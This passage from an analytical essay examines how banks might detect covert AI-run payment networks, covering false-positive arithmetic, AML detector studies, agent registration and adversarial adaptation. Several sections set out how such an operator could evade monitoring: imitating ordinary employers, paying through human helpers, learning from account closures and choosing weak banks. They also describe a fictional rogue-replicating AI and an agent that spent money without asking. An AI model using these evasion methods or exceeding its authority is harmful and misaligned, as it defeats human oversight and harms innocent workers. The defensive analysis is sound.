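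Adding a second check could help more than refining the first. Suppose the first uses payments, the second uses company records, both are equally good, and investigators open a file only when an account fails both. How much the second check helps then depends on whether the two are wrong about the same accounts.

| Method | Guilty accounts flagged | Innocent accounts flagged | Precision | Hours of review |
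|---|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 900 | About 100,000 | 0.9% | 33,600 |
| Two checks with independent mistakes | 810 | About 100 | 89% | 300 |
| Two checks, where the second flags 10% of the innocent accounts that failed the first | 810 | About 10,000 | 7.5% | 3,600 |

The hours assume 20 minutes per alert, a figure from *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* (2026).

Before any check, the odds that an account is guilty are about 1 to 100,000. A flag multiplies those odds by 900 (the recall, 0.9, divided by the false-positive rate, 0.001), which brings them to about 1 to 111. An independent second flag multiplies them by 900 again, to about 8 to 1. If the second check instead flags a tenth of the innocent accounts that the first one flagged, its flag multiplies the odds by only 9.

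In practice, different checks would probably flag many of the same innocent accounts. A bank might flag the genuine hosting start-up with a founder abroad for sending money overseas soon after opening, a register search might flag it for using a formation agent's address, and a carrier might flag it for having boxes delivered to a storage unit. All three flags would arise because the firm is new, small and run from a distance. Adding more types of record would still improve precision, but slowly. If every further check also flagged a tenth of the remaining innocent accounts, it would take four checks to reach 87 per cent precision, and 344 of the 1,000 guilty accounts would escape.

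A bank could measure this overlap without any confirmed cases by running both checks on its ordinary customers, almost all of whom are innocent, and counting how many fail both. The most useful extra checks are probably those that flag innocent people for unrelated reasons, such as asking a worker whether she ever spoke to the client. Private messages might provide another, though reading them would intrude on privacy in the ways already described. Pooling bank records reduced false positives by about 80 per cent in the Aurora simulation, but the same reduction here would still leave 20,000 innocent accounts flagged and a precision of about 4 per cent.

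A tip raises the share of correct flags much more. Suppose a worried contractor leads the police to 500 accounts connected to his paymaster, and 45 of them serve the network. The original detector would flag about 40 of the 45 and probably at most one of the others. Even if it wrongly flagged a tenth of the others, nearly half its flags would be right.

### What happens to real alerts

*Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* applies similar arithmetic to hypothetical payment volumes. In one scenario, fixed rules would raise about 533,000 alerts a day and a trained model about 255. The model's alerts could be handled by 12 to 14 analysts, while the rules would require nearly 30,000 analysts working at the same speed. The model raises few alerts because it flags only the most likely cases, and the paper does not claim that it would find most laundering.

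*Detection, Attribution, Narration* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model at the Singapore bank OCBC that scores 20,000 to 30,000 cases a week for signs that a customer is a money mule. Analysts can investigate about 100 of them. In a month of live use, the model raised 302 alerts, and analysts confirmed 89 per cent of them. The old rules had raised 211 alerts a month, of which analysts confirmed 61 per cent. By those figures, confirmed mules rose from about 129 to about 269 a month, and false alerts fell from about 82 to about 33.

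OCBC could reach this precision partly because mules are far more common than the accounts sought in the hypothetical search. If analysts confirm 89 mules in a week when the model scores 25,000 cases, at least one case in 280 is a mule, compared with one account in 100,000 in the hypothetical search. Zhang and colleagues also report 82 per cent recall, but they measured it only on cases that analysts had reviewed, and nobody knows how many mules were among the thousands of other cases.

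Cases that survive a bank's own review become suspicious activity reports. American firms filed 4.8 million of these in fiscal year 2025, up from 4.3 million in 2022, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). Britain received 866,616 in the year to March 2025, according to CILEx Regulation's *UKFIU SARs Annual Report 2025* (2026). Banks filed about 85 per cent of the British reports, according to the National Crime Agency's *Suspicious Activity Reports Annual Report*. These totals leave out the alerts that banks discarded, so they can't show what share of alerts leads to a report.

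It is also hard to tell how many reports the police use. In 2022 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that FinCEN received only limited data on this from law enforcement, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Government watchdog* (2022). According to FinCEN's latest review, people under investigation in five FBI programmes appeared in about 20,000 suspicious activity reports filed that year, or 0.4 per cent of the total. Other agencies use the reports too, and some reports become useful years later, so the share the police use must be higher.

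There is a better measurement for another kind of report, which banks must file whenever a customer moves more than $10,000 in cash in a day. Law enforcement agencies used FinCEN's search portal to look at about 5.4 per cent of the cash reports filed between 2014 and 2023, according to RegReport's *Report recommends raising threshold for filing cash transaction reports* (2024), which summarises a GAO study. The $10,000 limit has not changed since 1972. Adjusting it for inflation would have raised it to $72,880 by 2023 and removed at least 90 per cent of the cash reports each year.

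People disagree about how useful reports from banks and other businesses are to American tax investigators. Only 11.7 per cent of the investigations they opened in fiscal year 2025 began with such a report, a figure the Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, cites in arguing that the reports have become less valuable for four years in a row. But 88.6 per cent of the investigations opened involved a main subject who already appeared in at least one report, so the reports may be more useful for building a case than for starting one. That would not help much with a covert network, because investigators would have no name to look up.

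### Do AI assistants make investigators better?

An AI assistant could help with a long queue by tracing money, summarising files or drafting reports. Researchers have tested all three, though rarely in a working bank.

*AMLBench* (Fu, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tested money tracing on 24 real cryptocurrency cases from 2018 to 2025. An agent running on GPT-6 Astra received a few known transfers, searched the surrounding records, and submitted the transfers it judged to belong to the case. On average, 81 per cent of the transfers it submitted did belong to the case (precision), and it found 60 per cent of the case's transfers (recall). In the three largest cases, each with more than 48,000 relevant transfers, it stopped after retrieving fewer than 2.5 per cent of them, and its recall was below 2 per cent.

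In two smaller cases, by contrast, the agent found nearly all the relevant transfers, but about 99 of every 100 addresses it named were absent from the researchers' record of the case. That record may be incomplete, but police who treated everyone on the agent's list as a suspect could trouble many innocent people. Fu and colleagues ran each case only once and did not compare the agent with human investigators.

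The evidence on drafting is weaker. *Co-Investigator AI* (Naik, Dintakurthi and colleagues, 2025) reports time savings of 61 per cent from a system that drafts suspicious activity reports. Six investigators rated the efficiency gains at an average of 3.06 out of 5, and the paper converts that rating to a percentage, though no one timed the work. When the team gave raw case data directly to language models, the models invented transactions in complex cases, and checking the drafts used up any time saved.

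At OCBC, a language model explains each alert to the analyst in a few sentences. Analysts said this made alerts easier to assess. Reviewers of 20 test cases rated the chosen model's factual accuracy at 4.2 out of 5. All three models compared sometimes overstated how much a warning sign had contributed to a customer's score, occasionally by a factor of ten.

The most careful experiment concerns phishing emails rather than payments. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025), a study by a Microsoft employee, randomly assigned 167 security analysts to work with or without a Microsoft assistant that sorts suspicious emails. Analysts with the assistant found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute, or about three times as many under more pessimistic assumptions. Most of the gain came from letting the assistant close emails it classified as harmless without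 an analyst reading them.

Bono also planted mistakes, including malicious emails that the assistant appeared to have cleared. Analysts who saw its verdict missed 46 per cent of these emails, compared with 17 per cent for analysts working alone. This seems the most worrying result for detecting covert networks, because a busy analyst would have little reason to look again at a small payroll if an assistant had described it as routine.

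### What a mistaken flag costs

A flag in an analyst's queue does little harm until someone acts on it. Suppose a bank freezes the account of an honest cleaning firm the day before payday. The firm can't pay its 45 cleaners, some of them miss their rent, and a client finds another contractor. American law forbids a bank to tell a customer that it has filed a suspicious activity report, so the firm's owner may never learn what he needs to explain. A gig worker whose platform suspends him loses his income and the ratings that brought him work.

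FinCEN's yearly review counts reports, searches, arrests and convictions, but not customers who lost an account after a mistaken report. That makes it hard to weigh the harms of monitoring against its benefits.

Mistaken flags will probably harm some groups more than others. OCBC's model relied most on the customer's age, how many accounts they had opened, and how recently they had opened one. Older customers tended to get higher scores, perhaps because criminals recruit them as mules. Accounts with little activity also scored higher. Flagging more older people doesn't necessarily mean more mistaken flags, and the model produced fewer false alerts overall than the rules did. But someone who rarely uses a bank account may also find it harder to challenge a decision or live without the account. OCBC leaves out gender and ethnicity, but Zhang and colleagues warn that age and country can still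 introduce discrimination.

Even a correct flag can hurt someone who has done nothing wrong. Many of the 900 accounts found in the hypothetical search might belong to people like the worker who plugged in the servers. They did an ordinary job for a client they believed was real, and closing their accounts would punish them for being deceived.

There is still a serious case for monitoring. Suspicious activity reports helped British authorities deny criminals £230.4 million in the financial year ending 2023, or 36 per cent of the total, according to the UK government's *Economic Crime Plan 2 outcomes progress report*. In the United States, 2,795 people were convicted in fiscal year 2025 in FBI cases that involved bank reports. FinCEN's rapid response programme also returned $95.5 million to fraud victims that year, though it depended on victims noticing that their money was gone. If a covert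 AI network were buying materials for a weapon, many people would accept a large number of unnecessary file reviews to find it, but they might reasonably object to the same number of account closures.

That is a reason to match the response to the strength of the evidence. OCBC's analysts already do something like this. When an alert involves little money, they can watch the account for a few weeks before deciding. Trained staff still make the final decisions.

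*When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (Deng, 2026) proposes a stricter rule. A bank would let software approve or block payments only in types of case where recent human audits had shown the software to be reliable, and people would review the rest. In simulations on three datasets, software could decide 67 to 84 per cent of cases. For covert AI networks, a person would have to make every blocking decision under this rule, because there are no confirmed cases to audit against.

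*Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (Torres, Cheng and Hu, 2026) describes an assistant that must explain its recommendations by citing evidence for each important claim and listing contrary evidence. The system then changes one fact, such as removing a suspicious payment, and checks whether the recommendation changes as it should. The tests used only synthetic data. This method could help an analyst spot a weak accusation, but the customer would still need a way to answer it.

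Feedback on reports would help too. Britain's National Crime Agency does not routinely tell those who file reports about the outcome, so a bank may never discover that it reported an innocent customer. Its model could then learn to flag similar people.

### Would it help if honest AI agents declared themselves?

A growing number of honest people may let AI agents spend money for them, and some of those payments could look like a covert operator's. If honest agents identified themselves, investigators could concentrate on the rest. The idea has a detailed advocate in Peter Denton, whose *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?* appeared in September 2025 on Bank Underground, a blog where Bank of England staff give their personal views. He lists five possible rules:

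1. Owners would have to register any wallet that an agent controls.
2. Financial firms would control the software connections that agents use more tightly.
3. Agents could spend only on certain things, or only up to a limit.
4. Firms would flag unusual payments by agents and refer them for further review.
5. Authorities would have powers ready to cut agents off in high-risk situations.

Denton argues that this is practical because most payments pass through a small number of banks, card networks and payment firms, which already enforce sanctions and check identities. Withdrawing an AI's access to these services could work as an off-switch, since an AI without money can't do much on a large scale in today's economy. The authorities could also relax the rules if the danger turned out to be smaller than feared.

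Registration would shrink the search only if nearly everyone took part. Suppose honest users let agents run 2 million of the 100 million accounts, and a detector recognises 90 per cent of agent-run accounts and never mistakes a human-run account for one. Without registration, it would flag 1.8 million honest accounts along with 900 covert ones. If honest users registered 95 per cent of their agent-run accounts, it would still flag 90,000 of the rest, and only 1 per cent of flagged accounts would be covert. At 99.9 per cent registration, 33 per cent would be. These numbers are again hypothetical, and no such detector exists.

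Payments in 2026 still look a long way from that. Denton noted that Visa, Mastercard and PayPal had announced plans to build payments into AI agents' work, but banks can't necessarily recognise an agent that can pay. Luna's purchases go through as Andon Labs'. An agent that uses its user's login to access a bank account can look just like the user. Labels on job sites are no better so far, since RentAHuman marked almost every early advert as human.

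A bank could check a registered agent's credential much as it checks a card. The credential would prove that a known agent had made a payment, but a payment without one might not have come from a human, because a covert operator could leave the credential out.

This is the main objection to relying on registration, and it applies differently to the three kinds of operator. The rules would work best on an AI that goes beyond its instructions, because its user has no reason to hide it. Denton gives the example of a journalist whose shopping agent spent $31 on a dozen eggs, including fees and a tip, without asking him first. A spending limit or a required confirmation could have prevented the purchase. A human who uses AI to run a covert network would avoid registering, and so would an AI acting for no one.

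Either could pay through a human's account. The man who signed the storage company's papers for $300 might open an account in his own name and type in each payment after receiving instructions by message. The bank would have a real customer who passed its identity check and made every payment himself. He would control the account, so it might not count as an agent's wallet. A spending limit on registered agents also would not apply to him.

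Denton expects human and AI activity to become harder to tell apart, and he accepts that criminals may exploit poorly supervised wallets. He argues that enforcement only needs to make misuse difficult, not stop all of it. Cryptocurrency would offer another way around the rules, though he thinks exchanges could still act as checkpoints.

Compulsory registration might also give banks legal grounds to investigate. A bank has little reason to question a lawful payroll, even if it suspects that software is making the decisions. If running an unregistered agent were an offence, evidence of one would justify asking who was in charge. But the law would also give an operator another reason to hire a person to make the payments.

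That person would need to be reliable, because he could keep the money or go to the police. He would resemble an ordinary money mule in one respect, and banks already look for mules. They would find it much harder to detect him if he had used his account normally for years before the operator's first payment.

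## Can defenders keep up with an AI that learns to look normal?

A helper who had used his bank account normally for years would be very hard to detect, but an operator can't always find such people or wait for them. It could start with whoever is available, see which accounts the banks close, and change its methods for later accounts. Banks change their methods too, so each side's methods go out of date.

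### The case for the operator

An AI could imitate honest employers, millions of which pay wages, buy equipment and rent storage. It could run several imitations at once, such as ten small firms that pay on different days and word their job ads differently. If banks closed the accounts of three firms, the other seven could drop whatever those three had in common. A human criminal could do the same, but would need time and staff to keep ten false businesses consistent, while an AI could do the paperwork for all ten.

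*AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline* (Ånestrand, 2025) takes this idea much further in a fictional scenario that branches off from the better-known *AI 2027*. In mid-2026 someone publishes an AI that can copy itself onto rented computers without human control, and people send out copies with some cryptocurrency to get them started. By November about 100,000 copies are running, 70 per cent of them mainly to earn money. Governments can't remove them all without closing most of the world's data centres, which would cost too much. Countries later make cloud companies check their customers' identities, but many of the AIs get past these checks by hacking, or by paying, persuading, deceiving or coercing people into helping.

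These numbers are one writer's forecast. In the scenario, the authorities still go after the most harmful AIs first and shut down many that fail to hide what they are doing.

The networks that survived a campaign of shutdowns would tend to be well hidden even if none of them had learned anything. Suppose there are 100 networks, of which 90 are conspicuous and ten are quiet. Each month, investigators shut down half of the remaining conspicuous networks and one in 20 of the quiet ones. They would close about 45 networks in the first month and about one in the seventh. By then they would have closed more than 90 per cent of the networks, but most of the survivors would be quiet ones that their methods rarely find. They couldn't tell from the number of closures alone whether few networks were left or they were failing to find the rest.

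Someone who notices a network may also choose not to report it. In Ånestrand's scenario, a cloud company realises that a capable AI is probably renting its computers. The authorities would probably confiscate the AI without compensation if the company reported it, so someone at the company copies the AI and sells access to it. Banks are legally required to report suspicions, but a landlord or a small job site might not be, and reporting would lose them a customer who pays on time.

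Economic theory suggests that wealth helps an operator hide. *Transaction monitoring in search of professional money launderers* (Rose and Jensen, 2025) models launderers who spend some of their resources on concealment. In the model, wealthy launderers may rarely be detected, and heavier penalties can reduce the amount of laundering that banks detect, presumably because they make hiding more worthwhile. These results are purely theoretical, but if they hold for an AI, the most dangerous operator would be one with a good income, since it could afford to waste money on looking ordinary.

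### The case for the defenders

To get its task done, a network must pay its workers and tell them what to do, however ordinary it looks. The operator can disguise these payments and instructions, but it can't leave them out.

An operator also needs more workers to keep each payment small enough to look normal. Moving $1 million a month in payments of $2,000 per worker takes 500 workers. Suppose each worker has a 1 in 1,000 chance in any month of telling the police, a bank or a platform that something seems wrong. The table shows how the size of the payments affects the chance that all the workers stay silent for a year.

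| Monthly payment to each worker | Workers needed | Chance that nobody talks in a year |
|---|---|---|
| $500 | 2,000 | Practically zero |
| $2,000 | 500 | 0.25% |
| $10,000 | 100 | 30% |
| $50,000 | 20 | 79% |

The 1 in 1,000 figure is invented, and workers who read the same news story might all become suspicious at once. But the table shows why an operator can't escape detection just by making payments smaller. Smaller payments are less likely to trigger a bank's alarm, but they require more workers, any of whom might report the scheme.

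The argument is much weaker against small networks. With only three workers, the same assumption gives a 96 per cent chance that nobody talks in a year. The operator also doesn't have to send all its money through people, since a company can pay a supplier $1 million in one transfer. The difficulty of looking normal therefore limits large payrolls most. A small network could still do serious harm, as in Yudkowsky's story, where the AI needed only one person to mix the vials.

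Researchers who model money laundering by humans disagree about whether more helpers make a scheme safer. The general view in the 2023 version of a paper by Jensen, Ferwerda and Wewer was that risk rises with the number of people involved, so launderers have a reason to use fewer. But *A microeconomic foundation for optimal money laundering policies* (Imanpour, Rosenkranz and colleagues, 2019) uses a game-theoretic model in which a core group of criminals spreads its proceeds over as many launderers as it can find. Adding launderers makes an arrest more likely but limits how much money the group can lose in any one arrest. Which effect matters more probably depends on how easily investigators can get from one helper to the next. In the three-firm example, the 45 contractors had never heard of each other, but their wages all led back to one account.

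Human criminals have trouble finding helpers. Ferwerda's *The money laundering market* describes a fragmented illegal market in which high search costs and uncertainty lead to local monopolies. An AI that offers ordinary-looking jobs could avoid that market, because its workers don't need to be willing to break the law. It could also recruit quickly. If it made offers to about half the applicants, hiring 500 people would take 1,000 interviews, or 83 to 250 hours at the pace of Luna's interviews. That is two to six working weeks for a human recruiter, but an AI could hold many of the interviews at the same time.

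AI makes a large workforce cheaper to hire. It doesn't reduce the number of people who could inform on the network, but it may reduce how much they can reveal. A human gang usually has middlemen who know part of the plan and can testify about it. In a network of 500 workers run entirely by an AI, every worker might be an honest person who knows about only one errand, so a worker's report would be more useful for finding the paymaster than for explaining the network's purpose.

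Fraudsters already get people to run much riskier errands, such as collecting cash or gold from victims in person. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counts about 725 complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center about scams that used such couriers. Losses came to $311.8 million, or about $430,000 per complaint.

### Do launderers know the banks' secret limits?

An operator has to know a bank's limits to stay just inside them. The American $10,000 limit for cash reports is public, but banks also set confidential limits for their own alerts. Employees at several banks have helped criminals launder money, so an insider could leak these limits. Jensen, Ferwerda and Wewer (2025), in *Searching for Smurfs*, looked for signs that launderers at one bank knew its confidential limits.

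The bank was Spar Nord in Denmark, which has about 440,000 customers and where Jensen worked. The data covered about 50,000 payments of one type and 250,000 of another, all from 2019. The researchers kept the types and the limits secret. Their test had four steps:

1. They sorted the payments by size into bands. In their simulations, the top of each band was roughly twice the bottom, and one band ended exactly at the limit.
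2. They fitted a smooth curve to the bands away from the limit. The curve gave an estimate of how many payments would fall near the limit if nobody were avoiding it.
3. They added any excess of payments just below the limit to any shortage above it.
4. They repeated the calculation on 10,000 random resamples of the payments, and counted the result as evidence of smurfing only if at least 95 per cent of the answers were above zero.

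Suppose the limit is $10,000. The curve predicts that 8 per cent of payments will fall between $5,000 and $10,000, and 5 per cent between $10,000 and $20,000. The bank finds 8.6 per cent in the lower band and 4.7 per cent in the upper one. The excess of 0.6 and the shortage of 0.3 add up to 0.9 percentage points, which would suggest that some customers are splitting large payments to stay under the limit.

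The researchers first tried the test on artificial payments in which they had planted smurfing. When they split 0.5 per cent of the payments, every version of the test detected the smurfing. When they split 0.1 per cent, no version detected it in the smaller dataset, and two out of three did in the larger one.

Jensen and colleagues found no evidence of smurfing in the real payments. The closest result was an estimate of 0.12 per cent for the larger group of payments, but slightly too many of the resampled answers fell below zero for this to count as evidence. Most of the other estimates were negative, meaning there were fewer payments just below the limit, or more above it, than the curve predicted.

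One of the negative results, an estimate of −3.2 per cent for the smaller group, weakens the finding. Splitting 0.5 per cent of the simulated payments had raised the same measure by only about 1.5 percentage points. The curve seems to fit the real payments less well than the simulated ones, and an error as large as the negative estimate suggests could hide some smurfing.

A second check didn't depend on the curve. Spar Nord stopped using the limit for the smaller group sometime in 2020 or 2021. If launderers had been staying below it, they might then have gone back to larger payments. The researchers compared payments from the last month under the limit with those from the same period a year later and found no significant difference, and using two months of data gave the same result. Longer periods did show differences, which they attribute to the Covid lockdown. This check would reveal smurfing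 only if the launderers had also learned that the limit was gone.

The study gives some reassurance that launderers weren't exploiting these two limits on a large scale in 2019, but Jensen and colleagues say it can't prove that the bank's monitoring works. The test is also designed for large numbers of payments rather than for one careful customer. In the smaller simulation, it missed 49 large payments that the researchers had split into 106 smaller ones, and many covert payrolls would make fewer than 106 payments a month. An operator that pays $2,000 wages might never come near a limit, so it wouldn't need to know what the limit is.

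An opponent that knows much more than a bank's limits can do more damage. Using simulated data, *Towards Adversarially Robust Multigraph Neural Networks for Financial Crime Analysis* (Heijmans, Bilgi and colleagues, 2026) found that a fully informed opponent could cut detection scores by up to a fifth, and that training the detector against such an opponent recovered much of the loss.

### What each side learns from an attempt

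A real operator would have to learn about the detector mostly by trial and error. The bank would be learning about the operator at the same time, and each would get different information from the same event.

| What happens | What the operator learns | What the bank learns |
|---|---|---|
| Payments go through | Nothing has stopped them so far | Nothing, unless they raised an alert |
| The bank reports the customer but leaves the account open | Nothing, if the bank keeps the report secret | Its own analyst found the activity suspicious |
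| The bank closes the account | Something caused concern, but not what | Little, and it can no longer watch the account |
| A worker goes to the police | Perhaps only that the worker has stopped replying | Nothing, unless the police ask for records |
| A court convicts someone | Whatever evidence became public | The same, often years later |

The second row depends on the American ban on telling customers about such reports, which is mainly meant to stop suspects from hiding their money or destroying records. Secrecy also helps against an operator that learns, because it doesn't reveal which behaviour attracted attention. A bank can't explain its suspicions to honest customers without also explaining them to a covert operator that has passed the bank's identity check.

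Closing an account reveals more to the operator, though how much depends on how often the bank closes accounts. Suppose the operator compares two ways of paying workers. If the bank closes 60 per cent of the accounts that use one method and 10 per cent of those that use the other, a dozen or so accounts of each kind would usually reveal the difference. If it closes 2 per cent and 1 per cent, the operator would need about 2,300 accounts of each kind to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. Each account needs a name that can pass an identity check, and usually involves a person who could tell others about the operation.

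An operator could therefore learn to avoid a crude rule quickly and with little effort, while a subtle difference in risk might take more effort to discover than it is worth. A bank can slow the learning further by waiting before it acts, as OCBC's analysts sometimes do when an alert involves little money. If it closes an account six weeks after the payment that raised suspicion, the operator can't easily tell whether that payment or some later activity led to the closure, but the network can also keep operating during those six weeks.

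Copies of an AI could share what they learn, as the agents in AISI's test and on OpenAI's message board did. Banks learn from each other more slowly, because they usually need some reason for concern before they can legally share a customer's details. So an eleventh bank may know nothing about a network that ten others have each seen for a month.

Confirmed cases reach banks very late. If a bank had labelled Christina Chapman's wage payments as criminal only after a court sentenced her for running the laptop farm, it could not have trained its model on the earliest ones until nearly five years after they were made. Jensen and colleagues also say that authorities generally give banks little feedback on the design of their monitoring systems.

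Banks could train models on their analysts' decisions, which arrive much sooner. But a model trained this way learns to find what those analysts already consider suspicious. If they always clear small payrolls, the model will learn to clear them too. Models trained on old examples also tend to miss new methods. In Project Hertha, the banks' models caught only a third of the illicit accounts in unfamiliar schemes.

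The operator seems to have the advantage in feedback, because it gets vague information within days or weeks, while the bank gets precise information years later, if at all. The bank could get faster feedback by running its own trials, in which staff open test accounts, imitate a covert payroll and see whether anyone notices. Because the bank set up the accounts itself, it would have correct labels on the first day. Such trials would cover only the methods that staff thought of, but the same AI tools that help an operator invent variations could also help the bank.

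### Which side changes faster

Defenders and the AI change in ways that are hard to measure on the same scale. The law has been slow to respond to evasion. The United States began requiring reports of large cash transactions under a law passed in 1970. By the mid-1980s criminals were splitting their cash to avoid the reports, and Congress banned the practice in 1986.

Criminal software changes much faster. In 2025, the FBI identified 63 new variants of ransomware, which locks a victim's computer until someone pays. Yet the ten most reported variants accounted for 56.8 per cent of reported incidents and almost half of reported losses, so defenders could prevent much of the harm without keeping up with every new variant. A covert network may also change more slowly than ransomware, because its operator has to find people for each new version.

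AI agents improved considerably between GPT-4's failed TaskRabbit errand in 2023 and Luna's hiring in 2026. We can't measure the rate of progress from these two examples, partly because the tasks and the amount of human help differed so much. But a detector designed around what an agent could do in 2023 would assume far more human involvement than an operator needs now.

A bank can't change its methods as freely as an operator can. An operator whose new disguise fails loses some accounts and perhaps a few workers, while a bank whose new model fails may harm thousands of customers. In the earlier example of 100 million accounts, raising the false-positive rate from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent would flag another 100,000 innocent people. The bank therefore has good reason to test a new model carefully, even when the delay helps an operator.

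The operator can't change payments it has already made, which gives defenders an advantage however quickly it adapts. A bank that gets a better model in 2028 can run it on payments from 2026, provided it still has the records, so the operator would have to look normal to future detectors as well as current ones. The same applies to company filings, delivery records and job adverts. A late discovery might not prevent the harm, but it could identify the network's accounts while some were still in use and give the bank the confirmed examples it now lacks.

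### What official fraud figures show

Criminals are already using AI, though the official figures are recent and incomplete. The FBI first included a count of AI-related complaints in its annual report on online crime for 2025, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*.

| FBI figures for 2025 | All complaints | AI-related complaints | AI-related share |
|---|---|---|---|
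| Number of complaints | 1,008,597 | 22,364 | 2.2% |
| Reported losses | $20.9 billion | $893 million | 4.3% |
| Average loss per complaint | $20,699 | About $40,000 | |

iTnews reports that investment scams accounted for $632 million, or about 71 per cent, of the AI-related losses. Investment scams are expensive with or without AI, with an average loss of about $118,500 per complaint, so any group of complaints that includes many of them will have a high average. The higher average loss therefore doesn't show that AI makes a scam twice as effective.

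Total losses also rose by about $4.3 billion, or 26 per cent, from 2024. Even if every AI-related loss had been new in 2025, recorded AI use would explain only about a fifth of the rise. The FBI warns that its AI figures may be too low, which seems likely because victims usually can't tell whether a person or a model wrote a convincing message.

The costliest frauds still use a lot of human labour. Cryptocurrency investment scams cost Americans $7.2 billion in 2025, and the FBI says criminal groups in Southeast Asia run most of them, using trafficking victims as forced labour. The scammers contact people by text message, social media or dating apps, then spend a long time gaining their trust. A language model could write many of these messages. If it replaced the workers, there would also be no trafficked insiders who might escape and describe the operation.

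The fraud figures are better evidence of an AI's ability to deceive people than of its ability to run a covert payroll. They also suggest that an operator could raise money by fraud, though fraud, unlike lawful freelance work, would leave victims who complain.

Defenders have had some success against these scams. The FBI says that Operation Level Up, its effort against cryptocurrency investment scams, has reduced potential losses by more than $500 million since 2024. That is small compared with the $7.2 billion lost in 2025 alone.

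### What banks could use and what they do use

Banks use a mix of old and new defences. OCBC has used machine learning on live cases to find money mules, and Spar Nord combines its limits with other rules and models. But Jensen and colleagues say that many monitoring systems still rely on simple limits like the original $10,000 rule. To avoid those systems, an operator may need to do little more than make small payments over a long period.

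The most powerful methods for finding a spread-out network are further from everyday use than simpler ones. Aurora and Hertha combined information from many banks, but only in simulations, and Swift's trials used test transactions. Simulations show what defenders could build, but an operator has to get past only the checks that banks and platforms actually run. Some platforms have not adopted even simple checks, as RentAHuman's crude fraudulent adverts showed.

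That difference matters more when the operator can choose where to do business. Suppose 19 of a country's 20 banks have an excellent detector and the last one has only old rules. A covert company could try several banks, lose a few accounts and settle at the weakest. Improving the detectors at the other 19 banks would not affect it there.

The operator has much less choice over where its workers bank. If 500 workers already have accounts spread evenly across the 20 banks, 475 of them will be paid through the 19 banks with good detectors. Each of those banks would have records of 25 workers paid by the same company. It could investigate the company even though the company banks elsewhere, but only if something about those 25 ordinary wages gave it a reason to.
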